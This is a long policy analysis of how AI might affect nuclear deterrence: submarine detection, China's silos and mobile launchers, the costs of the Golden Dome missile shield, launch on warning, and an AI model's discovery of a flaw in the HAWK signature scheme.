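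AI might help detect submarines more by combining methods than by improving any one of them. Suppose two sensors each raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of the places they check, for unrelated reasons. If a searcher acts only when both report a contact, false alarms fall to 0.01 per cent. But the searcher will also miss more real submarines. If each sensor independently detects a submarine half the time, both will detect it only a quarter of the time.

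### From one contact to a continuous track

After a searcher loses contact with a submarine, the boat may have gone in any direction. The area in which it could be is:

area = π × (speed × hours)²

The table assumes a boat moving at 5 knots, a quiet speed. The last column shows how many fixed sensors, each with a range of 5 nautical miles, would have a combined coverage equal to that area. Actually covering the area would take more sensors, because circles leave gaps unless they overlap.

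| Hours since contact | Furthest distance (nautical miles) | Area to search (square nautical miles) | Sensors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 79 | 1 |
| 6 | 30 | 2,800 | 36 |
| 24 | 120 | 45,000 | 576 |
| 72 | 360 | 407,000 | 5,184 |

A single detection therefore loses most of its military value within a day. An attacker who wants to destroy a fleet in one strike needs fresh positions for every boat at sea at the same time. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, a boat moving at 5 knots can be anywhere within an area of about 20 square nautical miles, which is small enough to be worth attacking. After six hours without contact, that area is more than 140 times as large.

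Keeping contact is hard even for a dense network. A boat that sails directly over a fixed sensor with a 5-mile range stays within its reach for two hours. On a 60-day patrol at 5 knots, the boat would cover 7,200 nautical miles, and the network would have to pass it from one sensor to the next at least 720 times. If each handover worked 99.9 per cent of the time, the network would have slightly less than an even chance of tracking the boat for the whole patrol. It could find the boat again after a failure, but a first strike could not succeed until it did, and the attacker would also need to know that every other boat was being tracked at that moment.

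Suppose eight submarines are at sea and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of knowing where each one is at a given moment. If these chances are independent, the attacker knows all eight positions only 43 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per boat, the figure is 92 per cent. A single surviving Columbia carrying 16 missiles with, say, four warheads each would have 64 warheads, more than three times the 20 that the earlier example treated as enough to deter. But if one breakthrough exposed the whole class, the chances would no longer be independent, and a 90 per cent chance per boat could mean knowing all eight positions up to 90 per cent of the time.

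False alarms are a separate problem, and the one where AI could make the most difference. If a patrol area of one million square nautical miles is divided into 10,000 squares, a sensor network that wrongly reports a submarine in 1 per cent of them produces about 100 false contacts on each scan, against eight real boats at most. An aircraft, ship or drone has to check each contact. If better software cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent, the network would produce about one false contact per scan, and the searcher could check nearly every contact. That would be a large military change even if the sensors' range did not improve.

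American missile submarines sail from only two bases, in Washington state and Georgia, so a rival could also wait outside and follow them instead of searching the open ocean. The calculation above would then matter only if the follower lost the submarine, which gives the United States strong reason to shake off any follower with escorts, decoys and searches of the waters near the bases.

### Whether the oceans will become transparent

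For part of the Cold War, the United States could detect noisy Soviet submarines at great distances using hydrophones on the seabed, and its attack submarines followed some of them. In 1969 the USS *Lapon* trailed a Soviet missile submarine for 47 days. The Soviet Union later learned from the spy John Walker how easily the Americans could hear its submarines, and it made new ones much quieter. The sea therefore does not always protect submarines, and a country may not know that its own have become easy to find.

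Predictions that the sea will become transparent now rest on the combination of cheap sensors, drones and AI. Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University made the most forceful one in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020). Using structured expert judgements about sensors, computing and countermeasures, they concluded that the oceans were likely, and on some assumptions very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s, when the first Columbia would be in the middle of its service life. They also doubted that countermeasures would keep up. Their study collected opinions in a disciplined way rather than measuring anything, and the experts could not know which sensors would work.

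In 2025 engineers led by Meng Hao, of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, reported simulations in which an AI system directed the hunt for a submarine, and the submarine escaped only about 5 per cent of the time. The result may well show that AI can plan a local search better than a human crew. It is much weaker evidence that AI can find submarines across an ocean, because the designers of a simulation choose the range of the sensors and how the submarine behaves.

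*A Stable Nuclear Future?* concludes that claims that cheap drones could make the ocean, or even selected areas of it, transparent are probably overstated. In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued more broadly that a country using AI would still have great difficulty finding, tracking and destroying all of a rival's submarines and mobile launchers at once. In its 2018 nuclear review, the Pentagon called submarines on patrol "virtually undetectable" and said it knew of no credible near-term threat to them, but it also promised to hedge against advances in detection.

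The sceptics have the better case for the next decade or so. Their argument depends on the short range of sensors and the number needed, and software alone cannot overcome either. New hardware also takes years to develop. The US Navy is replacing the ships that tow long strings of hydrophones, but GAO found that the functional design was only about 20 per cent complete in January 2026 and that the first ship had slipped four years, to July 2031. China builds ships faster, and a network of small drones might arrive sooner, but either would have to operate on a scale that outsiders could probably notice.

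The sceptics' case is much weaker for the 2060s and 2070s. Their objection that drones have little power and can detect submarines only at short range is based on today's batteries, sensors and prices. All three may improve over the coming decades, or much sooner if AI speeds up research as much as in OpenAI's tenfold example. A planner could reasonably believe that Columbia-class boats will be safe when they enter service, but that nobody can guarantee their safety for their last twenty years.

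### What the hunted boats can do in return

Quieting is the oldest countermeasure. By the sonar formula, a boat that gives off a tenth of the sound cancels a tenfold improvement in the listener's ability to hear it. The Columbia will have a shrouded pump-jet instead of an open propeller, and an electric motor that the Navy expects to be quieter than the mechanical drive in other American submarines. But each further reduction is harder to achieve, and a boat already much quieter than the surrounding sea gains little from being quieter still. Quieting also does nothing to prevent detection by magnetic sensors or lasers.

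Decoys make it harder for a searcher to tell which contacts are real submarines. If eight submarines put to sea with 40 drones that imitate their sound, a rival that cannot tell them apart would have to target all 48 in a first strike, though only one in six is a real submarine. AI could learn to spot the drones, for instance because a small drone cannot easily reproduce the magnetic field and echo of a 20,000-ton submarine, but the submarines' owner could also use AI to improve the decoys. A navy can also broadcast noise to mask its submarines, although the noise reveals roughly where they are.

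The cheapest response is to patrol somewhere else. Gossrow puts the Trident missile's range at well over 4,000 nautical miles, so a submarine can stay near friendly coasts, far from most hostile sensors, and still reach its targets. It can also slow down, dive below a layer of water that bends sound away from listeners, or wait under ice or in a storm until the danger passes. But retreating to a small protected area leaves a rival less ocean to search, and if AI learns submarine captains' habits from decades of data, a predictable hiding place is worse than none. Choosing patrol routes at random would help make submarines harder to predict.

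Finally, a navy can destroy or jam the sensors. In wartime this may be the most effective defence against a network of thousands of cheap drones, most of which have to send their data through satellites or cables. In a crisis it is dangerous, because the side that loses its sensors may think the other is about to strike. But a navy that leaves the sensors alone may fear for its submarines.

### Other countries' missile submarines

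Five countries besides India depend on missile submarines for part of their nuclear forces, but to very different degrees.

| Country | Missile submarines in service | Other nuclear forces of its own |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | Silo-based missiles, bombers |
| Russia | About 12 | Silo-based and mobile missiles, bombers |
| China | 6 | Silo-based and mobile missiles, bombers |
| France | 4 | Missiles carried by aircraft |
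| Britain | 4 | None |

Britain would have the most to lose because it normally keeps only one submarine on patrol. A rival with a 90 per cent chance of locating any given submarine would have a 90 per cent chance of locating Britain's whole force at sea, but a 43 per cent chance of locating all of eight American submarines at sea, assuming each detection is independent. Britain's four new Dreadnought-class submarines share a missile-compartment design with the Columbia, according to the Congressional Research Service. Any weakness in the shared design could affect both navies. France also usually has at least one submarine at sea, but its aircraft give it a second way to retaliate.

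Russia keeps many of its missile submarines in defended waters close to home, where its ships and aircraft can drive off enemy forces hunting them, and it also has mobile launchers on land. China's missile submarines are noisier than American ones and are still a small part of its nuclear force. China therefore has less to lose from better detection at first, and more to gain if it works against American submarines. That difference will shrink as China moves more warheads to sea.

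### What the US Navy can still change

The first two boats are under construction, and the Navy can change little in their basic design. The hull is 43 feet across, the reactor must last the life of the boat, and there are 16 missile tubes. Admiral Kirkland Donald told Congress in 2011 that choosing 16 tubes instead of 20 allowed a smaller reactor and the reuse of parts from the Virginia class. With 16 tubes each, twelve boats will have 192, compared with 280 usable tubes on the fourteen Ohios. Losing one boat would remove about 8.3 per cent of the tubes, compared with 7.1 per cent for an Ohio.

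Equipment inside the hull is easier to replace. The Navy updates the sonar and combat systems it shares with attack submarines about every two years, according to DOT&E, which lets a Columbia hear a hunter sooner than it could at delivery. AI added through these updates can help the hunted boat as much as AI helps the hunter. The Trident missile is due for replacement in about 2040, and a successor with a longer range would enlarge the possible patrol area. Each boat also has a midlife overhaul of about two years, and the first boat's should fall around 2050. The Navy could then fit new coatings or quieter pumps if the original design left enough spare space, weight and electrical power. Providing that spare capacity costs money now, and the Navy may never need it.

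Boats eight to twelve, which the Navy plans to buy between 2031 and 2035, offer the best chance of a larger design change. The Virginia class provides a precedent, since the Navy buys it in groups with revised designs, and the latest group in production includes acoustic improvements. A similar revision for the last five Columbias would need research results by about 2030, and it would add cost and delay to a programme with little room for either. *Decisions Facing US Navy for the Future of the Columbia Class Submarine* (Mortlock and Field, 2026), a case study for training programme managers, concentrates on planning, decision-making and affordability, which are also the source of most of the pressure on the programme.

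The Navy can change patrol routes, speeds and escorts within weeks if it learns of a new threat. Other parts of the nuclear force take longer to change. The Navy is considering keeping up to five Ohio-class boats in service beyond their planned 42 years, and in 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen closed missile tubes on the Ohios. The Navy is also developing a nuclear cruise missile that attack submarines could carry, which would spread some warheads over more boats. In 2023, a congressional commission recommended that the Navy buy more than twelve Columbias. Extra boats would add little if a new detection method exposed the whole class. Bombers and land-based missiles would still be available, because they do not depend on staying hidden at sea.

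The Navy cannot quickly replace the fleet. The Columbia will have taken 23 years from the first studies in 2007 to the planned start of operations in 2030. Late turbines, missing design instructions and a shortage of welders have slowed it down, and AI would help most with the design instructions. If a rival learned to track the boats in 2045 and the Navy began a successor that year on the same timetable, the first new boat would be ready in 2068.

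## China's missile build-up and the US Golden Dome shield

Unlike the United States, China keeps most of its nuclear force on land, where the main threats to it are better tracking of its launchers and a working American missile shield. China is building hundreds of underground missile silos. The United States is developing Golden Dome, a missile defence meant to include weapons in orbit. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told Congress in April 2026 that rivals are fielding missiles "designed to evade or overwhelm our existing defenses", according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. Chinese planners can cite Golden Dome as a reason to build more of those missiles. Each government is buying weapons to counter what the other might have in the 2030s, and neither knows how AI will have changed sensors and costs by then.

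### China's missile force in 2026

China has about 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). About 350 of them are new silos, of which 320 are in three northern desert fields at Yumen, Hami and Yulin. The silos there are about three kilometres apart and are meant for solid-fuel missiles, which crews can fire quickly. The other 30 new silos are for older liquid-fuel missiles. Most of the remaining 125 launchers are mobile launchers, which are large vehicles that carry and fire a missile. China also has about 300 mobile launchers for the DF-26, a regional missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

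Many of the silos may be empty. The Pentagon says China has loaded missiles into more than 100 silos in the new fields. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no widespread loading, though they may have missed some. In 2024 US intelligence reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly. Kristensen (2026) estimates that only about 34 of China's roughly 620 warheads were on missiles in January 2026, but that figure is very uncertain.

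The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030. China would have to add between 76 and 95 a year to reach that number, but the Pentagon reports that production has slowed. China's existing stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium are probably enough for about 1,000 warheads. To build many more, it would need new plutonium, which might come from two reactors that China describes as civilian. The Pentagon once projected 1,500 warheads by 2035, but its last three annual reports omit that figure.

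American forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal have a poor record. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020. In 2020 the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 200s. It expected that number to at least double within a decade, but by 2022 it counted more than 400.

### A shield whose size nobody outside the Pentagon knows

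President Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for a defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by major powers. He put the cost at $175 billion and expected the system to be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). The plan has since narrowed. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Guetlein said the priority was to defend against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation" such as North Korea. A first stage, due by 2028, would link existing defences, and a second, due by 2035, would add new technology such as directed-energy weapons.

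Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that would broadly carry out the executive order. That averages $60 billion a year, about three times Guetlein's $18.5 billion. The two estimates also cover different systems, because the Pentagon refused to brief CBO, which had to design its own. Without that information, outsiders also can't check Guetlein's complaint that they misunderstand the programme.

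About 60 per cent of CBO's total would pay for interceptors in space, the part of the plan that worries rivals most. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests should begin in 2027. Congress may not fund the rest of the programme. In 2025 it approved $24 billion for missile defence through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by simple majority. Trump asked for a similar bill to provide most of the 2027 money, but the Senate majority leader indicated in September that it was unlikely to pass. In November a Senate committee cut the $17 billion request and warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). Golden Dome's deputy director replied that work was continuing with money already committed (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing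 Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

American officials could reasonably conclude that the shield against China may never exist, but Chinese planners cannot rely on that. China's silo fields have been under construction for more than five years and are still unfinished. To have enough missiles in 2035, China must therefore decide how many to build before it learns whether the interceptors work.

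### Two ways to lose a second strike

China could lose its ability to retaliate if an attacker found and destroyed its launchers, or if a shield intercepted the missiles that survived. The earlier test for a second-strike capability needs one more term to cover both:

*N* × *p* × (1 − *d*) ≥ *R*

The new term, *d*, is the share of the surviving warheads that the shield stops. As before, *N* is the number of warheads, *p* the share that survives and *R* the number needed to deter. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China's intercontinental missiles can deliver just over 400 warheads. If a first strike destroyed 90 per cent of them, about 40 would remain, twice the 20 that the earlier example treated as enough. If there were no first strike but the shield stopped 60 per cent, about 160 would get through. But if the first strike destroyed 90 per cent and the shield then stopped 60 per cent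 of the rest, only about 16 would get through, fewer than the 20 needed.

This is why Beijing can fear a shield that Washington describes as a defence against North Korea. A system able to stop ten missiles at once would be almost useless against 300, but if only fifteen Chinese missiles survived an American first strike, it could stop most of them. Chinese planners judge the shield together with the American forces that could attack first, so it matters to them even if the United States doesn't intend a first strike.

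### Finding the mobile launchers

In peacetime China keeps most of its mobile launchers at known bases, and analysts estimate the number of the newest ones partly by counting garages in satellite photographs. In a crisis China would send the launchers out along roads and into forests and tunnels.

Radar satellites are the most useful sensors for tracking mobile missile launchers because radar works at night and through cloud, but they can produce far more images than people can examine. AI can search the images for vehicles of the right size, compare each scene with earlier ones, and learn which roads and clearings the launchers use. It can also match a possible launcher with radio signals or photographs from other satellites. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large constellation of radar satellites could expose mobile launchers to a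 first strike. He expects the United States to launch the first satellite of such a constellation in 2028.

Mobile launchers are easier to follow than submarines in that they can travel only on roads that can bear their weight. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher can travel 20 kilometres in the half-hour that a missile takes to arrive. Software tracking it with an image every minute would have to link positions less than 700 metres apart, but if the images came hourly, it would have to pick out the same launcher from all the trucks within 40 kilometres.

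Tunnels hide missile launchers from radar most completely, because radar cannot penetrate a mountain. Kristensen and colleagues argue that even a large nuclear power could not prevent some retaliation from launchers in tunnels across vast mountainous areas. That may be too confident, since satellites can monitor the entrances, an attacker can try to block them, and a launcher usually has to come out to fire. But the attacker would have to know every entrance and close them all at nearly the same time.

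Decoys are a cheaper defence. A dummy with metal reflectors can look like a launcher on radar, and the images used to train AI to recognise launchers may include few good dummies. China can also jam the radar or dazzle optical satellites with lasers. Russia had fielded such a laser, Peresvet, with at least five of its mobile-missile divisions by 2019, according to *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026).

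Even so, tracking threatens China's mobile launchers more than American submarines. Subtracting the new silos and the 18 older ones from China's total leaves roughly 107 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. About 21 would survive if an attacker lost track of one in five, but only five would if it lost track of one in twenty. AI could plausibly help an attacker make that improvement, because radar satellites already exist and the launchers are visible whenever they are in the open. This gives China a reason to have silos as well, since they do not depend on hiding. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each of about 370 silos would need some 740 warheads, nearly half the number New START had allowed the United States to deploy.

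### Why most interceptors are always out of range

A missile is easiest to destroy while its engines are burning, because it is bright and has not yet released its warheads or any decoys. This boost phase lasts three to five minutes, so an interceptor has to start nearby. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so nearly all of them are far from China when a missile takes off there.

Stein and colleagues size a constellation from the distance an interceptor can fly in time:

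reach = interceptor speed × (burn time − release time)

Release time is the delay between the missile's launch and the interceptor's, during which the defender has to detect the missile, identify it and decide to fire. Stein and colleagues assume that China's new silo missiles burn for about 190 seconds. With a 30-second delay, an interceptor that flies at 4 kilometres per second can travel 640 kilometres in the remaining 160 seconds. The Hami silo field is about 25 kilometres in radius, so a satellite up to 665 kilometres from its centre can reach at least some of its missiles. A circle of that radius covers 1.4 million square kilometres, while satellites whose orbits reach as far north as Hami pass over about 344 million square kilometres. Only about one satellite in 250 is within reach at any moment.

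The table applies this calculation to all 110 silos at Hami, with one interceptor for each missile. It leaves out the time an interceptor takes to accelerate, which makes the defence look more effective than it would be.

| Release time | Satellites needed if missiles burn for 190 seconds | Satellites needed if they burn for 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 33,000 | 201,000 |
| 30 seconds | 27,000 | 130,000 |
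| 15 seconds | 23,000 | 90,000 |

Starlink, the largest satellite constellation, has about 10,500 satellites. Faster interceptors would reduce the number required, but they need more fuel and weigh more.

AI could help most by shortening the release time, because it could recognise a launch sooner and choose an interceptor automatically. Cutting the delay from 30 seconds to 15 would reduce the number of satellites needed by only about 16 per cent. It would also leave practically no time for a person to decide, and the system might fire at a peaceful space launch. China can affect the number of satellites more by changing its missiles. If they burned for 100 seconds instead of 190, the United States would need almost five times as many satellites. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin estimated that a missile with such a short burn would need to be only 5 per cent heavier.

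CBO's estimate follows the same logic. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space* (2026), the constellation of 7,800 satellites in the estimate could engage only ten missiles at once, with two shots at each. Thin air at their altitude drags each satellite down within about five years, so the United States would have to buy roughly 30,000 over two decades to keep 7,800 in orbit. At an average of $22 million each, the satellites account for nearly all of the layer's $743 billion cost. Cheaper rockets would save little, because launches make up less than 5 per cent of that cost.

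Fewer radar satellites are needed than space-based interceptors, because each satellite can watch many launchers and can be used repeatedly. AI-assisted tracking is therefore likely to become affordable well before a large shield in space, the other threat to China's second strike.

### Testing the tenfold cost reduction

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to offset a weapon, divided by what the other side spent to add it. In Pimpale's example, an attacker adds a missile for $1 million and the defender needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it, so the ratio is 10 to 1 and the defender would lose a spending race. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the ratio would be 1 to 10, and building a shield would make sense.

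Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. But his example depends on a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, at which point the two sides would spend the same.

He justifies the tenfold figure by arguing that aerospace companies spend most of their money on mental work. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales take 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent covers production and launches, which involve a mixture of engineering, manual labour and purchased parts. If half of that share is material and physical work that AI does not make cheaper, AI would leave about 16 to 26 per cent of the total cost unchanged.

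Suppose the physical share of an interceptor's cost is a quarter. Even if AI made everything else free, it could cut the total cost by at most a factor of four. If AI made everything else ten times cheaper, the total would fall by a factor of about three. A tenfold reduction would require a physical share below 10 per cent, and a hundredfold reduction one below 1 per cent.

Pimpale partly answers this by pointing out that the price of purchased parts also includes mental work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite its orientation, can cost more than $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, spread over few units. Defence contractors also pay for security clearances and extensive paperwork. The physical share of an interceptor's cost may therefore be lower than it appears in the accounts. But it would have to be much lower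 across the whole supply chain, and someone would still have to test interceptors against real targets.

The next table shows what each saving would mean. The last column applies the one-in-250 figure to interceptors in orbit.

| Saving from AI | Price of one interceptor | Cost to stop a $1 million missile from the ground | Cost to stop it from orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $10 million | $2.5 billion |
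| Fourfold | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $625 million |
| Tenfold | $1 million | $1 million | $250 million |
| Hundredfold | $100,000 | $100,000 | $25 million |

Even with the hundredfold saving, the ratio for defences in space is still 25 to 1 in the attacker's favour. Pimpale's $1 million is a round number, and a real intercontinental missile costs far more. But CBO's design needs 780 satellites, costing about $17 billion, for each missile it can engage. Even if a Chinese missile with its silo and warhead cost as much as $100 million, the ratio would be about 170 to 1, and a tenfold saving would reduce it to 17 to 1.

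AI has a better chance of changing the cost ratio for ground-based interceptors, which stay within reach of the missile's path. The American SM-3 Block IIA costs almost $30 million, so firing two at each of three warheads would cost about $180 million. Cutting the interceptor's price by three-quarters would reduce that to $45 million, less than half the price of the hypothetical missile. But the defence would still have to tell warheads from decoys. If each missile also released ten convincing decoys, the cost would rise to about $195 million even at the lower price. AI's ability to recognise decoys could therefore matter more than its effect on prices.

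All these calculations assume that only American costs fall. If AI made Chinese missiles cheaper by the same factor, the ratio would not change. Pimpale says explicitly that his argument depends on a large AI gap between the two countries, so his forecast is best read as a description of what such a gap might allow.

### Competing explanations of the build-up

Beijing says it keeps its forces at the minimum needed for national security and will not use nuclear weapons first. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* reports that China claimed in a recent white paper that it "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race". But China has never defined the minimum it needs, which can keep growing as long as American defences do. By the formula above, a shield that stopped 60 per cent of the survivors would multiply the number needed by 2.5.

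Many American officials think China wants nuclear parity with the United States. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes the former head of US Strategic Command, who expected China's stockpile to at least triple by 2035, and President Trump, who said in October 2025 that China would be equal in five years. To match the American stockpile by 2030, China would have to add more than 600 warheads a year, several times the rate the Pentagon projects. Parity may still be a long-term aim, but even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile.

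Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, instead uses Chinese sources to argue that the size and shape of the force have followed the leaders' view of their main adversary since the 1960s. China built its force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union. A force meant for the United States has to survive more accurate weapons and get past missile defences, so it would be larger even if the strategy had not changed. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, puts less weight on strategy and more on widening gaps in how each side perceives the other. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that the build-up had a single cause, and include national prestige and the growth of Russian and Indian forces among the likely motives.

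The evidence best fits the view that China built the new silo fields so that its missiles could survive an attack. The fields are deeper inland than nearly all of its other intercontinental missile bases and out of range of American conventional cruise missiles. A government interested only in matching numbers would have had less reason to build there. But a force that can survive an attack also gives China more freedom to threaten others, for example in a war over Taiwan, and outsiders cannot tell from the silos alone which use its leaders have in mind.

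AI probably played only a small part in China's original decision to build the silo fields. Construction began in March 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT's release and almost five years before Trump ordered Golden Dome. By then the United States had left the treaty limiting missile defences, in 2002, and had spent years developing conventional weapons that could strike distant targets precisely. Chinese experts had long worried about both. Better tracking of mobile launchers may have strengthened the case for silos, but there is no direct evidence of this. AI could have much more influence on future decisions, such as how many silos to fill and how many warheads to put on each missile.

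China's missile silos look threatening to the United States whatever China's reason for building them, because missiles that can retaliate can also strike first. Several hundred of them could attack American silos and bomber bases. That strengthens the case for more American warheads, and China would then need even more missiles for enough to survive an American first strike.

### Launching before the attack lands

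Launch on warning is a cheap answer to both dangers, because the missiles would leave their silos before an attack could destroy them, and a few hundred fired together would swamp any shield now planned. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards this posture, which Chinese writers call "early warning counterstrike". It cites China's quick-firing silos, exercises and early-warning satellites, of which China probably had five by early 2025. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, also thinks the sensors and chain of command are better evidence of a change in doctrine than the number of warheads.

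In a November 2021 exercise, Chinese officers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. Its commander launched on the spot instead of evacuating. Kristensen and colleagues note that nobody has established whether the battalion had a nuclear role. They add that silos and warning satellites would let China disperse and fire quickly in a crisis without committing it to launch on warning.

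China's practice of storing warheads apart from its missiles is the best evidence against a full shift to launch on warning, because China cannot retaliate within minutes with missiles that have no warheads. To be ready to launch on warning at all times, its leaders would have to hand warheads over to the Rocket Force, whose commanders they have repeatedly purged for corruption. They are more likely to have the warheads mounted when a crisis begins. But American satellites might detect this, and the United States could not easily tell whether China was preparing to retaliate or to attack.

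The warning time may also be short. Pimpale estimates that a submarine-launched missile on a low, flat path could travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. China's leaders would have to confirm the attack and give the order within that time, relying on sensors they have never used in a nuclear crisis. If one false alarm reached them each year and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of convincing them to launch, the risk of a mistaken launch over a silo's 50-year life would be about 5 per cent. AI might recognise some false alarms, but it could also produce new ones, and using it in nuclear command raises other problems.

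Pimpale expects governments to rely more on launch on warning as soon as they believe AI may undermine their forces, long before anyone has built the satellites or interceptors. This is the most plausible part of his argument, because it depends on what governments fear and could hold even if his cost forecast is wrong.

### Russia's unusual delivery systems

Russia has enough missiles to overwhelm any shield the United States could build soon, but it is still developing weapons that would avoid one. When President Putin presented several of them in March 2018, he described them as a response to the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

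Sarmat, a heavy missile that had its second successful test in May 2026, has the range to reach the United States over the South Pole, according to Putin. Most American warning radars and interceptors face north. Avangard, a glider that a missile releases at very high speed, manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere, below the height at which many interceptors work. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile meant to fly low for very long distances, and Russia said in October 2025 that one had flown 14,000 kilometres. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo, so no missile defence could stop it.

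Russia has also worked on a less conspicuous change to how missiles release their warheads. A missile normally carries its warheads on a single small vehicle, called a bus, which releases them one by one. In 2017 Russia tested an arrangement in which each warhead has its own engine. An interceptor that arrived after the warheads separated could destroy only one of them. Stein and colleagues note that some analysts think China's new DF-61 missile uses the same method. In July 2021, more than three years before Trump ordered Golden Dome, China also tested a weapon that travelled around the world before releasing a glider.

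These weapons vary in how much they would help an attacker. Poseidon and Burevestnik are far too slow to destroy American missiles before the United States could fire them, so they make more sense for retaliation. American planners still have to consider that Russia could send them out before a war and that they might arrive without warning. Sarmat's southern route is more dangerous in a crisis because it could shorten the warning before an attack on American leaders, and Guetlein now lists defending against that kind of attack as a priority for Golden Dome. An Avangard could turn late in its flight, so the United States might not know whether it was heading for a city, a command centre or a missile field.

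Russia and China could also attack the shield itself. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended interceptor satellites for about one-fortieth of the satellites' cost. Real anti-satellite weapons are probably much more expensive, but even if the estimate is considerably wrong, destroying the satellites would still be cheaper than building them. American officials say Russia is also developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, which could disable satellites over a wide area. Moscow could regard such a weapon as insurance against Golden Dome, but it would look to Washington like preparation for a first strike because it might disable the satellites that warn of a nuclear attack.

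If Congress stopped paying for replacements, the interceptors would fall out of orbit within about five years, while the silos China built and the new missiles Russia developed partly in response could remain in service for decades.

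## The HAWK break and the replacement of military encryption

An AI model has already overturned an assumption in cryptography that a long-range security plan could have relied on, though there is no public evidence that AI has made missile submarines or mobile launchers easy to find. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a method of signing digital messages to prove who sent them. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years without finding the flaw. No military system relied on it yet, but a few years later armed forces might have been building it into equipment meant to last for decades.

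### What HAWK was for

A digital signature shows that a message came from a particular sender and that nobody has altered it. The sender produces the signature with a secret number, the private key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. A military radio, for example, can check the manufacturer's signature before it installs new software. An attacker who worked out the private key could forge the signature and install their own software on the radio.

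Most digital signatures today use RSA or elliptic curves. To break RSA, an attacker has to find the two large prime numbers whose product is in the public key. Elliptic curves rely on a different problem and allow shorter keys. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would solve both problems quickly on a large quantum computer. Nobody has built one large enough. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks, lists 21 as the largest number factored with Shor's method on real hardware.

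The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is therefore replacing both with "post-quantum" methods, which should resist ordinary and quantum computers alike.

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024 and is still looking for more signature methods. In May, NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) listed HAWK among nine methods that had reached the third round. According to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), many saw HAWK as a successor to Falcon, a method NIST had already chosen, because it was fast and its signatures took only 555 bytes. Small signatures matter on slow military links, and the table shows how long each signature would take to send over a hypothetical 2,400-bit-per-second radio link.

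| Signature method | Size in bytes | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve, in use today | 64 | 0.2 seconds |
| HAWK | 555 | 1.9 seconds |
| Falcon | 666 | 2.2 seconds |
| HAWK with keys about twice as large | 1,221 | 4.1 seconds |
| ML-DSA, the main new standard, smallest version | 2,420 | 8.1 seconds |

### Sixty hours and $100,000

HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes a simple lattice that has in effect been rotated, and an attacker has to work out the rotation. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make this easier, but they had not settled whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Mythos Preview found one, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

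The symmetry roughly halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a private key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38. At a billion steps per second, that would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, so an army that had already adopted one of them would have lost much of its safety margin, but its signatures would not have become easy to forge. To restore the margin, the designers would have had to double the key size, and HAWK would then have lost its size advantage over Falcon.

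One Anthropic researcher, who knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, worked with the model and mostly gave advice on matters such as keeping track of ideas. Several AI agents did the mathematics. One rejected the crucial idea too early, and another found a way to make it work. Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, at least four weeks before it published the attack on 28 July. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day, after confirming the result.

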